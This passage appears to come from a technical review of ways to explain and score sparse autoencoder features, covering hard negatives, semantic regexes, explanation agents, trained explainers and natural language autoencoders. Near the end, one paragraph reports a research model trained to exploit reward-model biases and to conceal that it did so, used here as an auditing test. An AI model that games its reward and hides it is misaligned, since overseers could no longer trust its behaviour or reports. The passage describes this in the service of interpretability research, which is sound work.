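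Gao and colleagues built each feature's patterns from up to 16 activating examples and measured recall on 16 others. For one feature, whose examples mention pranks and puns, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another, whose examples are full of dates, times and other numbers, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05. Patterns for TopK features had more than 1.5 times the recall of patterns for ReLU features and only slightly lower precision. They take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations. But results for such simple patterns don't measure how precise explanations in English are.

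Gao and colleagues also proposed a score that penalises false alarms in proportion to the harm they do. N2G predicts the value of every feature, the decoder turns the predictions into an activation vector, and GPT-2 Small carries on from there. Before decoding, the program multiplies each feature's predictions by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,a]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

where $s$ is the predicted value and $a$ the true one. If an explanation predicts a value of 1 on 100 tokens, and the feature is on at only one of them with a value of 5, the factor is 5/100 = 0.05. The predictions shrink to almost nothing, so the explanation adds very little to the reconstruction. With N2G's predictions in place, GPT-2 Small still did better than with a baseline that explained only pairs of adjacent tokens.

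Dugan and colleagues checked explanations more directly. They build detectors of AI-written text from SAE features so that a person can read why a detector flagged a document, which only works if the features' explanations are right. For some features, they had language models turn the explanation into a regular expression, a pattern that a program can search for, and compared its matches with the feature's activations. About half of these explanations were nearly perfect, with an F1 score of at least 99.5%. The rest were too broad to varying degrees.

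The check was informal and could have understated or overstated how accurate the explanations were. A badly written regular expression would make a good explanation look wrong. But only explanations about particular words or symbols can be written as regular expressions, and those are probably easier to get right than most.

The same researchers used Google's Gemini to rewrite documents, removing only what an explanation describes. On academic peer reviews, the resulting change in the detector's verdict correlated well with the feature's calculated importance (0.69 to 0.81). This is good evidence that the explanations cover what the features respond to. However, this test can't detect an explanation that is too broad. If a feature responds only to "Hello Tom" but its explanation says "Tom", removing every "Tom" also removes every "Hello Tom", so the explanation still passes.

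### Why a balanced test misses the problem

Most scoring methods use about as many activating as non-activating excerpts, while in ordinary text a feature is nearly always off. Suppose a feature is on in 0.01% of contexts. Its explanation has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly fits 1% of the contexts where the feature is off. On a balanced test it scores (90% + 99%) / 2 = 94.5%. In a million ordinary contexts, the result looks very different:

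| | Feature on | Feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contexts | 100 | 999,900 |
| Contexts that fit the explanation | 90 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 contexts that fit the explanation activate the feature, a precision of 0.9%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of contexts where the feature is on, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

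Precision would reach 50% in this example only if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.009%, or about one in 11,000 contexts. A test with 100 random inactive excerpts can't measure a rate that low. Even if the false-alarm rate were 1%, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 excerpts. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.009%, a researcher would need about 33,000 inactive excerpts without a single false alarm, so one mistake by the scorer would spoil the result. Testing on excerpts that resemble the activating examples but don't activate the feature takes far less text, because errors are most likely there.

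### Contrasting text

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select non-activating sentences that resemble the activating ones. For the "Hello Tom" feature, one such sentence would be "Tom, how are you?" In a test with 50 activating sentences and 50 random ones, the explanation "the word 'Tom'" scores close to 100%. If the 50 non-activating sentences all contain "Tom", its score drops to 50%, the same as guessing. Ma and colleagues found that such similar sentences refute explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods.

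EleutherAI had suggested another source of contrasting text, namely excerpts that activate a different feature with a similar decoder direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used such excerpts, often called hard negatives, to test explanations of 100 random features in each of eight language models. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the explanations and Mistral Small 24B used them to predict whether the feature was on, and then the two models swapped roles. Each feature had up to 50 activating excerpts, 50 random inactive ones and 50 hard negatives. These are the average AUROC scores for four of the models, where guessing gives 0.5:

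| Model | Qwen explains: random | hard | Mistral explains: random | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Hard negatives lowered the score for all eight models in both arrangements, by 0.04 to 0.16. With random excerpts, features of Gemma 2 9B seem clearly better explained than those of GPT-2, but with hard negatives the difference almost disappears. The explanations of Gemma's features were apparently better at identifying the general kind of text, but no better at distinguishing a feature from its neighbours.

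The features, rather than the explanations, may cause some of the drop. For example, absorption could keep the "starts with S" feature off on an excerpt containing "short", making the excerpt a hard negative that even the best explanation gets wrong. More broadly, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), by Tian and colleagues, reports that most features that seem interpretable have poor sensitivity, meaning they often stay off on text similar to their activating examples. A low score on hard negatives therefore shows that a feature and its explanation don't match, but not which of them to change.

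A corpus is also no help if it never contains "Tom" without "Hello". Someone then has to write the missing sentence, which a language model can do. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to features that seem to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing activations on reasoning and other text, so a feature may respond only to words that often accompany reasoning. To test this, the team inserted tokens into text to see whether the tokens alone would activate the feature. They also had a language model search for counterexamples, including versions of strongly activating reasoning texts that turn the feature off. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that SAEs can favour simple cues that co-occur with reasoning,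 and that researchers should try to refute the explanation that a feature represents reasoning before accepting it.

### Explanations with a fixed structure

A contrasting example can refute an explanation only if the explanation's prediction is clear. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi therefore split each explanation into components, which also lets it cover features with more than one meaning. They also refine it over several rounds with a tree-based method. They report that both the splitting and the refinement improved the explanations.

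In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced English sentences with a small formal language, much as Huang and colleagues had suggested in 2023. To build the language, they looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added a component whenever they found a recurring pattern that it couldn't yet describe.

| Component | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | `[:symbol color:]` matches "color" |
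| Lexeme | Any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` matches "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | Any word in a category | `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue" |
| Context | A pattern, but only in a certain setting | A colour in the context of politics matches "Green Party" but not "green apple" |
| Sequence | Several parts in order | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches "3 p.m." |
| Alternation | Either of two parts | "and" or "or" |
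| Optional part | A pattern with or without one of its parts | "a red rose" or "a daisy", where the colour is optional |

In this language, the correct explanation of the "Tom" feature would be `[:symbol Hello:][:symbol Tom:]`.

GPT-4o mini wrote semantic regexes and ordinary explanations for 100 features per layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, then scored both on detection, fuzzing and the four measures from *FADE*. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of explanation are equally accurate. Their statistical test ruled out semantic regexes scoring more than 5% worse on clarity in all three dictionaries, but on detection and responsiveness in only one dictionary each. GPT-4o mini had learned the semantic regex language from a short description and a few examples, so even rough parity is a good result.

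Semantic regexes are also shorter and more consistent. Their median length is 41 characters, against 139 for delphi's format and 55 for OpenAI's 2023 format. When GPT-4o mini explained the same feature from different samples of activating text, it wrote identical semantic regexes 33.6% of the time, compared with 0% for delphi's format and 12.2% for OpenAI's. Consistent wording makes it easier to notice that two features do the same thing. Features in later layers needed semantic regexes with more components and more fields, so the components also give information about the model.

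In a user study, 24 AI experts read explanations of 12 GPT-2 features. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. Their score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss, so reading an explanation too broadly or too narrowly would lower it. On 9 of the 12 features, participants scored as well or better with semantic regexes than with the other format. This is fairly weak evidence, because a result like this would occur at least 7% of the time if the two formats were equally good.

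Both formats sometimes misled participants. One ordinary explanation described the phrase "expected to" as often indicating anticipation or prediction. One participant concluded that a sentence merely mentioning the phrase would not activate the feature, but the sentence activated it strongly. The semantic regex for this feature, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, omits this distracting detail. The ordinary explanation worked better for a feature that responds to days of the week in full sentences. Its mention of "specific events" led people to write longer phrases, while the semantic regex, which gave only the category, led many to write a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly.

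The researchers chose features for which both explanations were accurate, so the study measured how well people understand good explanations, not how often explanations are good. The formal language alone doesn't prevent overly broad explanations. GPT-4o mini saw only each feature's ten strongest examples, without contrasting text, so it could easily have written `[:symbol Tom:]`. For polysemantic features, it sometimes wrote long lists of unrelated symbols. But the notation does make such mistakes easier to see and test.

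### Agents that run their own tests

In 2023, OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to invent counterexamples and revise explanations. Agents repeat this cycle many times and decide for themselves what to test next. SAGE, the system that Han and colleagues built in 2025, works in these steps:

1. An explainer reads the feature's ten strongest examples from Neuronpedia and writes four rival explanations.
2. For each explanation, a designer writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right.
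3. The system runs the text through the language model and its SAE and records the activation.
4. An analyser compares the activation with the prediction. It accepts the explanation, rejects it after repeated failures, or refines it if the prediction was partly right. If the result plainly contradicts the prediction, it can also keep the explanation for now and request another text to find out why.
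5. When the system has accepted or rejected every explanation, or has run out of turns, a reviewer combines the accepted ones.

GPT-5 played all of these roles. Neuronpedia's usual method, also using GPT-5, explained one feature of Qwen3 4B as responding to English contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". Another feature, from Gemma 2 2B, was explained as responding to locks in programs that run several tasks at once. SAGE confirmed that the feature responds to such code in several programming languages and found that it does not activate on "He turned the lock on the door".

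Han and colleagues measured generative accuracy, which is how reliably new text written from an explanation activates the feature, and predictive accuracy, which is how well the explanation predicts activations on existing text. They tested ten features in each of four layers. These are the averages over the layers:

| Model | Generative: Neuronpedia | SAGE | Predictive: Neuronpedia | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
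| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy roughly doubled, but a large gain was likely because SAGE tests something close to it in every cycle. This measure also favours narrow explanations. If a feature responded to both "can't" and "won't", text written from the explanation "can't" would activate it every time. Such an omission would lower predictive accuracy, which improved less, and not at all in one layer of Qwen. With ten features per layer, a difference of 0.02 could come from a single feature.

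*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system with two agents, one of which finds features. This agent runs groups of prompts through the model, such as Spanish and non-Spanish text, and looks for features that are much more active on one group. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps only 0.2% to 4%. The features found for five language families, and for topics such as code and mathematics, were clearly more active on new prompts in the matching language family or topic than on random prompts.

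The other agent refines explanations. For each candidate, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not. It then ranks the candidates on seven metrics, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts, and uses the weakest metrics to decide what to revise. For one feature, the original explanation was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. All the revised ones mentioned informal French, which the original had missed. For another feature, explanations about code, medical research and pharmacology all scored about equally well, and the agent flagged the feature as polysemantic.

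To test whether refinement helps, the researchers recorded how often the top-ranked explanation was a revised one and not the original:

| Model that wrote the explanations | Features | Revised explanation ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

They conclude that refinement consistently beats the original explanation, but these results don't support that. The agent made up to four revisions. If it made all four and the five explanations were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. That share would be lower where the agent stopped early. With Gemini and Claude, revised explanations ranked first very close to 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first for about 37% of features, well above the 20% expected by chance, so it was better than a typical revision. The metrics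 that guided the revisions also picked the winner, which gives revised explanations an advantage. The French example shows that refinement can correct a serious mistake, but the win rates don't show that it usually improves an explanation.

### An agent, delphi and human experts

In *Automating Interpretability with Agents* (2026), Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent with delphi and with people. They first checked delphi's explanations of 50 Gemma 2 2B features by hand and judged that 19 (38%) failed. Seven didn't capture the right range of text, and seven described the input although the feature was about the next token. Two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of the wrong explanations was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

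The agent could look at examples from a feature's full activation range, see which tokens the feature promotes, steer the model, and request a score for a draft explanation. Its most useful tool tested an explanation on new text, including sentences that should not activate the feature, pairs that differ in only one respect, and cases designed to prove the explanation wrong. For example, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to check a feature that seemed to respond to "video". The sentences didn't activate the feature, which turned out to be about recorded evidence.

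The human explanations came from interpretability researchers who used Neuronpedia, tested their own prompts and steered the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote the explanations for delphi and the agent and scored all three sets. The results cover 27 features:

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
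| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts averaged about 68% across the three scores, compared with 82% for the agent and 84% for delphi. The post's summary lists 58% for the experts, but that is their detection score alone. The experts had the best score on only one feature. The agent and delphi had the best score on 13 each, so the gap of two percentage points between them means little. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or at least $6,000 for a dictionary of 16,000 features. At the prices EleutherAI estimated for its own pipeline in 2024, that many features would cost about $14 to $91, depending on the language model. The agent's cost is one argument for training a model to write good explanations in a single pass, which researchers tried in 2026.

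Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features themselves may limit the scores. If a feature is polysemantic, or splitting or absorption has given its concept odd boundaries, no short explanation can predict it well. They consider their results weak evidence for this. The agent's and delphi's scores had a correlation of 0.81 across features, so the choice of feature mattered much more than the choice of method. Scores were also lower for features whose activations are spread over many different tokens. The best explanations averaged 91.6% for features where one token accounted for at least half of the total activation, and 76.7% for features where no token accounted for a tenth. Each of these groups had only five features, however, and explanations of varied features may also be harder for the scorer to apply.

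A ceiling would explain why the agent didn't beat delphi, but not why the experts did so much worse than both. A flaw in the score is a more likely reason for the experts' results, as one feature clearly shows. Delphi's explanation of it, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% in detection, while the expert's scored 59%. The expert wrote that the feature is on at "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and at "to" in "to date". This covers everything in delphi's explanation and adds two phrases that are rare in random text, so a scorer that applied it correctly should have done about as well as with delphi's.

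Another expert explanation, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% in detection, although the researchers had found it accurate when they tested it by hand. Guessing would give about 50%, so the scorer must have misapplied it systematically. The expert explanation of a third feature said that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This scored 55%, against 85.5% for delphi's description of the input, because detection doesn't measure how well an explanation describes the output. The experts came close to the other two only on embedding scores, which don't require a language model to apply the explanation to each excerpt.

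The agent's behaviour supports the same conclusion. It rarely used steering, because what it learned from steering didn't raise its score. On one feature, it tested several theories, then rephrased its explanation 45 times seeking a 2% improvement, without investigating further. A simple script that tried several kinds of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both delphi and the agent. If the script's advantage was real, the other two could have scored higher. But the script may have won only by picking the luckiest of several noisy scores, in which case some of the differences between methods are also noise.

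The usual scores also rise only slightly when an explanation that is too broad is corrected, which is what agents do best. Suppose 1% of excerpts contain "can't" and 4% contain some other contraction with "n't". For a feature that responds only to "can't", the explanation "contractions with 'n't'" would score about 98% on a balanced test with random inactive excerpts. Narrowing it to "can't" would raise the score by only about two percentage points, but raise precision in ordinary text from 20% to 100%. This may be why SAGE improved so much less on predictive than on generative accuracy. A ceiling is still plausible for features that respond to many different tokens, but researchers would have to establish it by scoring careful explanations on contrasting text, with a scorer that can apply their qualifications correctly.

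## Language models trained to explain features, 2026

Agents and earlier pipelines prompt a general-purpose language model to find the pattern in evidence about a feature, such as activating text or the tokens the feature promotes. They need new evidence for every feature of every new dictionary. A trained explainer takes the feature's decoder direction as a vector and writes an explanation in a single pass, without that evidence.

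### Asking a model to describe a vector

Two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, had tried this without training. They take a vector from inside a language model and put it back in while the model reads a different prompt. The prompt asks what a placeholder word means, and the vector, multiplied by a constant, replaces that word's embedding. If the vector represents a concept, the model may describe the concept as if it had read the word for it.

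The answers are unreliable because they depend on the constant. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, report that different vectors need different constants and that most work only within a narrow range. Outside that range the model still writes fluent, confident definitions, so a bad answer is hard to recognise. They illustrate this with a feature for event handlers in program code. The score is the share of texts written from an explanation that activate the feature:

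| Source | Explanation, shortened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Existing explanation | "The assistant should complete a code snippet" | 2% |
| Untrained, constant 1 | "a small hill or mound of earth" | 0% |
| Untrained, constant 2 | "a device or system that detects and reports a specific event" | 17% |
| Untrained, constant 3 | "a formal meeting or gathering" | 3% |
| Trained, constant 1 | "Event listener and callback function definitions in code" | 100% |

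This is an extreme case, which they chose for illustration.

One remedy is to train the model that reads the vector. *LatentQA* describes a language model fine-tuned to answer open-ended questions about activations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Neuronpedia's explanations of the model's own SAE features. A judge rated how well its explanations of new features matched Neuronpedia's, giving an average score of 0.76 out of 1. SelfIE scored 0.40 with the best of five constants. Copying the explanation of the most similar training feature scored 0.59, so the fine-tuned model had learned to do more than copy explanations from similar features.

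Qwen3 8B, trained on the same Llama features, scored 0.70. Li and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals. Part of the advantage may come from the explainer's existing ability to process the vectors. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.64 when the layer that translates vectors between the two models started from random values, but 0.74 when the researchers first trained that layer to align the two models' vectors.

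Pepper and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which transforms the vector $h$ before it enters the prompt:

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter adds 4,097 trainable parameters, one for $\alpha$ and 4,096 for $b$. The bias $b$ is the same for every feature, yet it accounts for about 85% of the improvement in predicting the existing explanations. When given a vector of zeros, the adapter produces generic explanations in the style of its training data. Some of the improvement therefore comes from learning what explanations usually look like.

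### Ranking explanations by measured activations

An explainer that only imitates existing explanations gets no signal when they are wrong. In June 2026, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, added feedback from the model whose features they were explaining:

1. The explainer learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's explanations of 10,000 to 40,000 features from their decoder directions.
2. For each of 5,000 to 10,000 other features, it writes six candidate explanations.
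3. Another language model writes four short texts from each candidate. The candidate's score is the highest activation of the feature in any of them.
4. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred explanation. The rejected one is normally the best of those that score at least 15% lower.
5. Training makes the preferred explanation more likely relative to the rejected one. Steps 2 to 5 then run once more with the improved explainer.

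If the candidates score 80, 75, 60, 20, 0 and 0, the preferred explanation is the one that scores 80 and the rejected one scores 60. Because the rejected explanation may be fairly good, the explainer learns finer distinctions than right versus wrong. But the program drops features for which no candidate reaches a minimum activation, so the explainer gets no feedback on the features it explains worst.

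The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi(y_w)$ and $\pi(y_l)$ are the probabilities that the explainer assigns to the preferred and rejected explanations, $\pi_0$ stands for the same probabilities before this round of training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The constant $\beta$ is 0.1 in the first round. If training doubles the preferred explanation's probability and halves the rejected one's, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

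One feature of Gemma 2 9B had the Neuronpedia explanation "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about HTML written from that explanation did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's explanation named the Dart programming language and its core library, and a text written from it reached an activation of 135.5, compared with the highest value stored on Neuronpedia of 80.6.

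GPT-5 explained one feature of Llama 3.1 8B as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'", but a text generated from that explanation had zero activation. SAEExplainer wrote that the feature responds to film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text listing three such titles reached 12.4, against a stored maximum of 3.0. He et al. call GPT-5's explanation a hallucination, but "hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s", so the explanation is better described as too broad. SAEExplainer's explanation could be too narrow, since the text doesn't show whether the feature also responds to "hates" outside film titles, as in "she hates Paris".

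They compared the methods on 300 new features per layer, using generative accuracy, here the share of ten sentences that reach more than half of the feature's stored maximum:

| Model and layer | Neuronpedia's default | Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
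| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6% | 44.4% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2% | 18.8% | 26.6% |

SAEExplainer also scored best in five of the six layers on each of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input and output tests. It learned its first explanations from Neuronpedia's default ones, so the large gains over those must come mainly from the feedback. The smaller gains over Claude are harder to interpret, because generative accuracy measures almost the same thing that training rewards. He and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing, but both stages favour explanations that name one strong trigger and omit the others. When they raised the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose and the output score fell. They conclude that selecting for the highest activation narrows an explanation's meaning.

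A test with people is more independent of the reward. Three annotators read an explanation and chose which of two similar texts activates the feature. On average, they chose correctly for 43.7 of 50 features with SAEExplainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default ones. Guessing would average 25. These results support the claim that SAEExplainer improves on the default explanations, but its three-feature lead over Claude could be due to chance.

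### Training on filtered explanations

In *SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026), Meng, Guo and colleagues tried to improve the training data instead. They first read 200 random Neuronpedia entries for a Gemma 3 27B SAE. For 155 features, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. Only 23 of the other 45 (11.5% of all 200) had an accurate explanation.

Qwen3 30B, acting as a judge, checked each explanation in two rounds against up to 12 strongly activating excerpts. A feature entered the training data only if its examples scored at least 4 out of 5 for consistency, its explanation scored at least 4 out of 5 for specificity, and the explanation fit at least seven of eight excerpts.

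The explainer reads a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:". At the layer to which the SAE belongs, the program adds the decoder direction $v$ to the activation $h_s$ of each of the last four tokens of the formatted prompt:

$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert_2}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the four activation vectors and $\alpha$ is usually 0.2. If the average length is 50, the program adds a vector of length 10. Training changes only the layers after the injection, along with the final normalisation and output layers. The token embeddings and all layers up to the injection stay frozen, so the decoder direction keeps the meaning it had in the original model.

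Meng and colleagues measured how often the judge rated a new explanation as agreeing with Neuronpedia's, using three test sets. One used the same standard as training, and the other two required perfect scores for consistency and specificity. One of these stricter sets covered the whole dictionary, and the other covered only low-numbered features, which tend to be more general in these Matryoshka SAEs.

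| Model and layer | Training pairs | Training standard | Strict, whole dictionary | Strict, low-numbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 12,000 | 19.6% | 14.6% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 22 | 12,000 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | 12,000 | 32.9% | 35.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 29 | 12,000 | 11.2% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 53 | 12,000 | 24.5% | 20.2% | 46.0% |
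| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

Larger models did better, and later layers usually did worse, perhaps because fewer layers remain to process the vector. Only the last two rows share an SAE, so differences between features may also affect the results. Training helped most at the start. Without training, the 27B model agreed with Neuronpedia on less than 3% of features, and training on 1,500 pairs raised this to between 36% and 74%.

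The 27B explainer also worked on a dictionary of 65,000 features from the same layer without further training, agreeing on 57% to 66%. For features of a smaller model, its vectors first have to be translated. Meng and colleagues ran ordinary text through both models and fitted an adapter $A(x) = Wx + b$ that predicts the large model's activations from the small one's. A decoder direction is a change in an activation, so the bias cancels:

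$$A(h + v) - A(h) = Wv$$

For the 1B model's features, the adapter with the 27B explainer agreed with Neuronpedia on 17% to 39% of them, slightly more than an explainer trained on the 1B model. For the 4B model's features, it did 5 to 7 points worse than that model's own explainer. The researchers used the low-numbered test set to decide when to stop training the adapter, so the results on that set are somewhat inflated.

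Meng and colleagues also injected directions absent from the explainer's training data, and they report selected examples. Adding half of the "love and enthusiasm" direction to half of the "coffee and its contexts" direction produced the explanation "love of coffee". This suggests that the explainer reads the vector rather than recalling a memorised name for each region of the space. The results for reversed directions are harder to interpret. Two features explained as "lessons learned" and "lessons" both became "lesson plan" when the researchers reversed their signs. Meng and colleagues see this as sensitivity to a direction's sign, but ordinary SAE features never take negative values, so there is no activating text to check the explanation against.

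### Agreement with explanations that may be wrong

In SAEVerbalizer, a language model wrote both the training explanations and the test references after reading examples that activate each feature. High agreement with the references shows that the explainer can predict, from a feature's direction, what such a model would write. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the explanation is correct.

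The filter checks only strongly activating excerpts, so the explanation "the word 'Tom'" would pass for the feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". The explainer learns to write explanations that are too broad in this way, and the test counts them as correct. These errors are even harder to catch because the judge is instructed to accept an explanation that is a subset or a superset of the reference. The judge would therefore probably count Neuronpedia's explanation about web development as agreeing with SAEExplainer's about Dart, although only one of them produced text that activated the feature.

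Filtering also restricts the agreement rates to features with consistent examples and a specific explanation, which were a small minority in the manual sample. The explainer still writes a short, confident phrase for any other direction.

A trained explainer can be better than its training data. Pepper and colleagues tested their best adapter on new features of Llama 3.3 70B. Texts written from its explanations activated the feature 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the existing explanations. Part of this gap arose because they selected the best of six explanations from the adapter. When they added five paraphrases of each existing explanation and selected the best, their rate rose to 60%. The remaining ten-point gap is better evidence of improvement, because activations don't depend on what the existing explanations claim.

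Pepper and colleagues compare training an explainer to regression, where a fitted line can be more accurate than the noisy points it was fitted to. Training can average out errors that differ from one explanation to the next. But if most of the training explanations are too broad because they were based on the examples that activate each feature most strongly, the explainer will learn to be too broad as well. Activation feedback like that used by He and colleagues can correct this shared error, but it is biased towards narrow explanations.

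All of these explainers also receive only a feature's decoder direction as input. The encoder and its threshold determine when the feature turns on, so the decoder direction may contain no sign of a gap caused by absorption, such as when a "starts with S" feature stays off on "short".

### Explaining a whole activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser turns an activation vector $h$ into a few short paragraphs $z$, and the reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into a vector $\hat{h}$. Where an SAE has a list of feature values between its encoder and decoder, an NLA has English text. The measure of success is the share of variance explained:

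$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Both copies first learn from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagines what a language model would be attending to at the end of a text. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for text that the reconstructor can turn into an accurate copy, with a penalty for drifting too far from its initial style, and the score rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

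An explanation of a feature predicts how the feature will respond to any text, so a researcher can test it by looking for a text that refutes it. An NLA's explanation concerns one activation at one token. Researchers can compare its claims about the input with the input itself, but they can't check its claims about the model's processing this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many claims about the input were false, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They also found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details. They recommend reading the explanations for recurring themes and confirming any hypothesis by other means.

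Researchers asked AI agents to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents using an NLA in this way could identify reward-model bias as the cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. SAEs showed features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias, and they did not reliably help the agents. However, NLAs take a lot of compute because they need about 500 tokens to explain each activation, whereas an SAE needs only one explanation per feature, which then applies to any text.

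### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Anthropic's announcement post, *natural language autoencoders*, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is the wrong test. They imagine an explanation that names the words a state responds to, such as "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing a gentler way to give bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words to find the right vector, in which case the claim about bad news could be missing or false without lowering the score. If that claim does affect the reconstruction, it is rewarded for moving the vector closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

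In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) had already measured something similar in a public NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. He replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one and recorded the drop in reconstruction quality, on a scale where mismatched activations score 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. Reconstructions from the original explanations averaged 0.84, and only 2.1% of 1,517 replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Paraphrasing hardly affected the reconstruction, while masking the content words ruined it, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the general topic.

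*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence that the verbaliser does more than rewrite the text the model was reading. The evidence comes from models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without using it. Explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbaliser could not have copied the word from the text, though it might have guessed it from the hints.

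The strongest answer to Šekrst and Geld is in the NLA paper, published five months before their critique. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the explanation of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match. In another test, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model give odd numbers more often. The words in an explanation can therefore correspond to states that affect the output.

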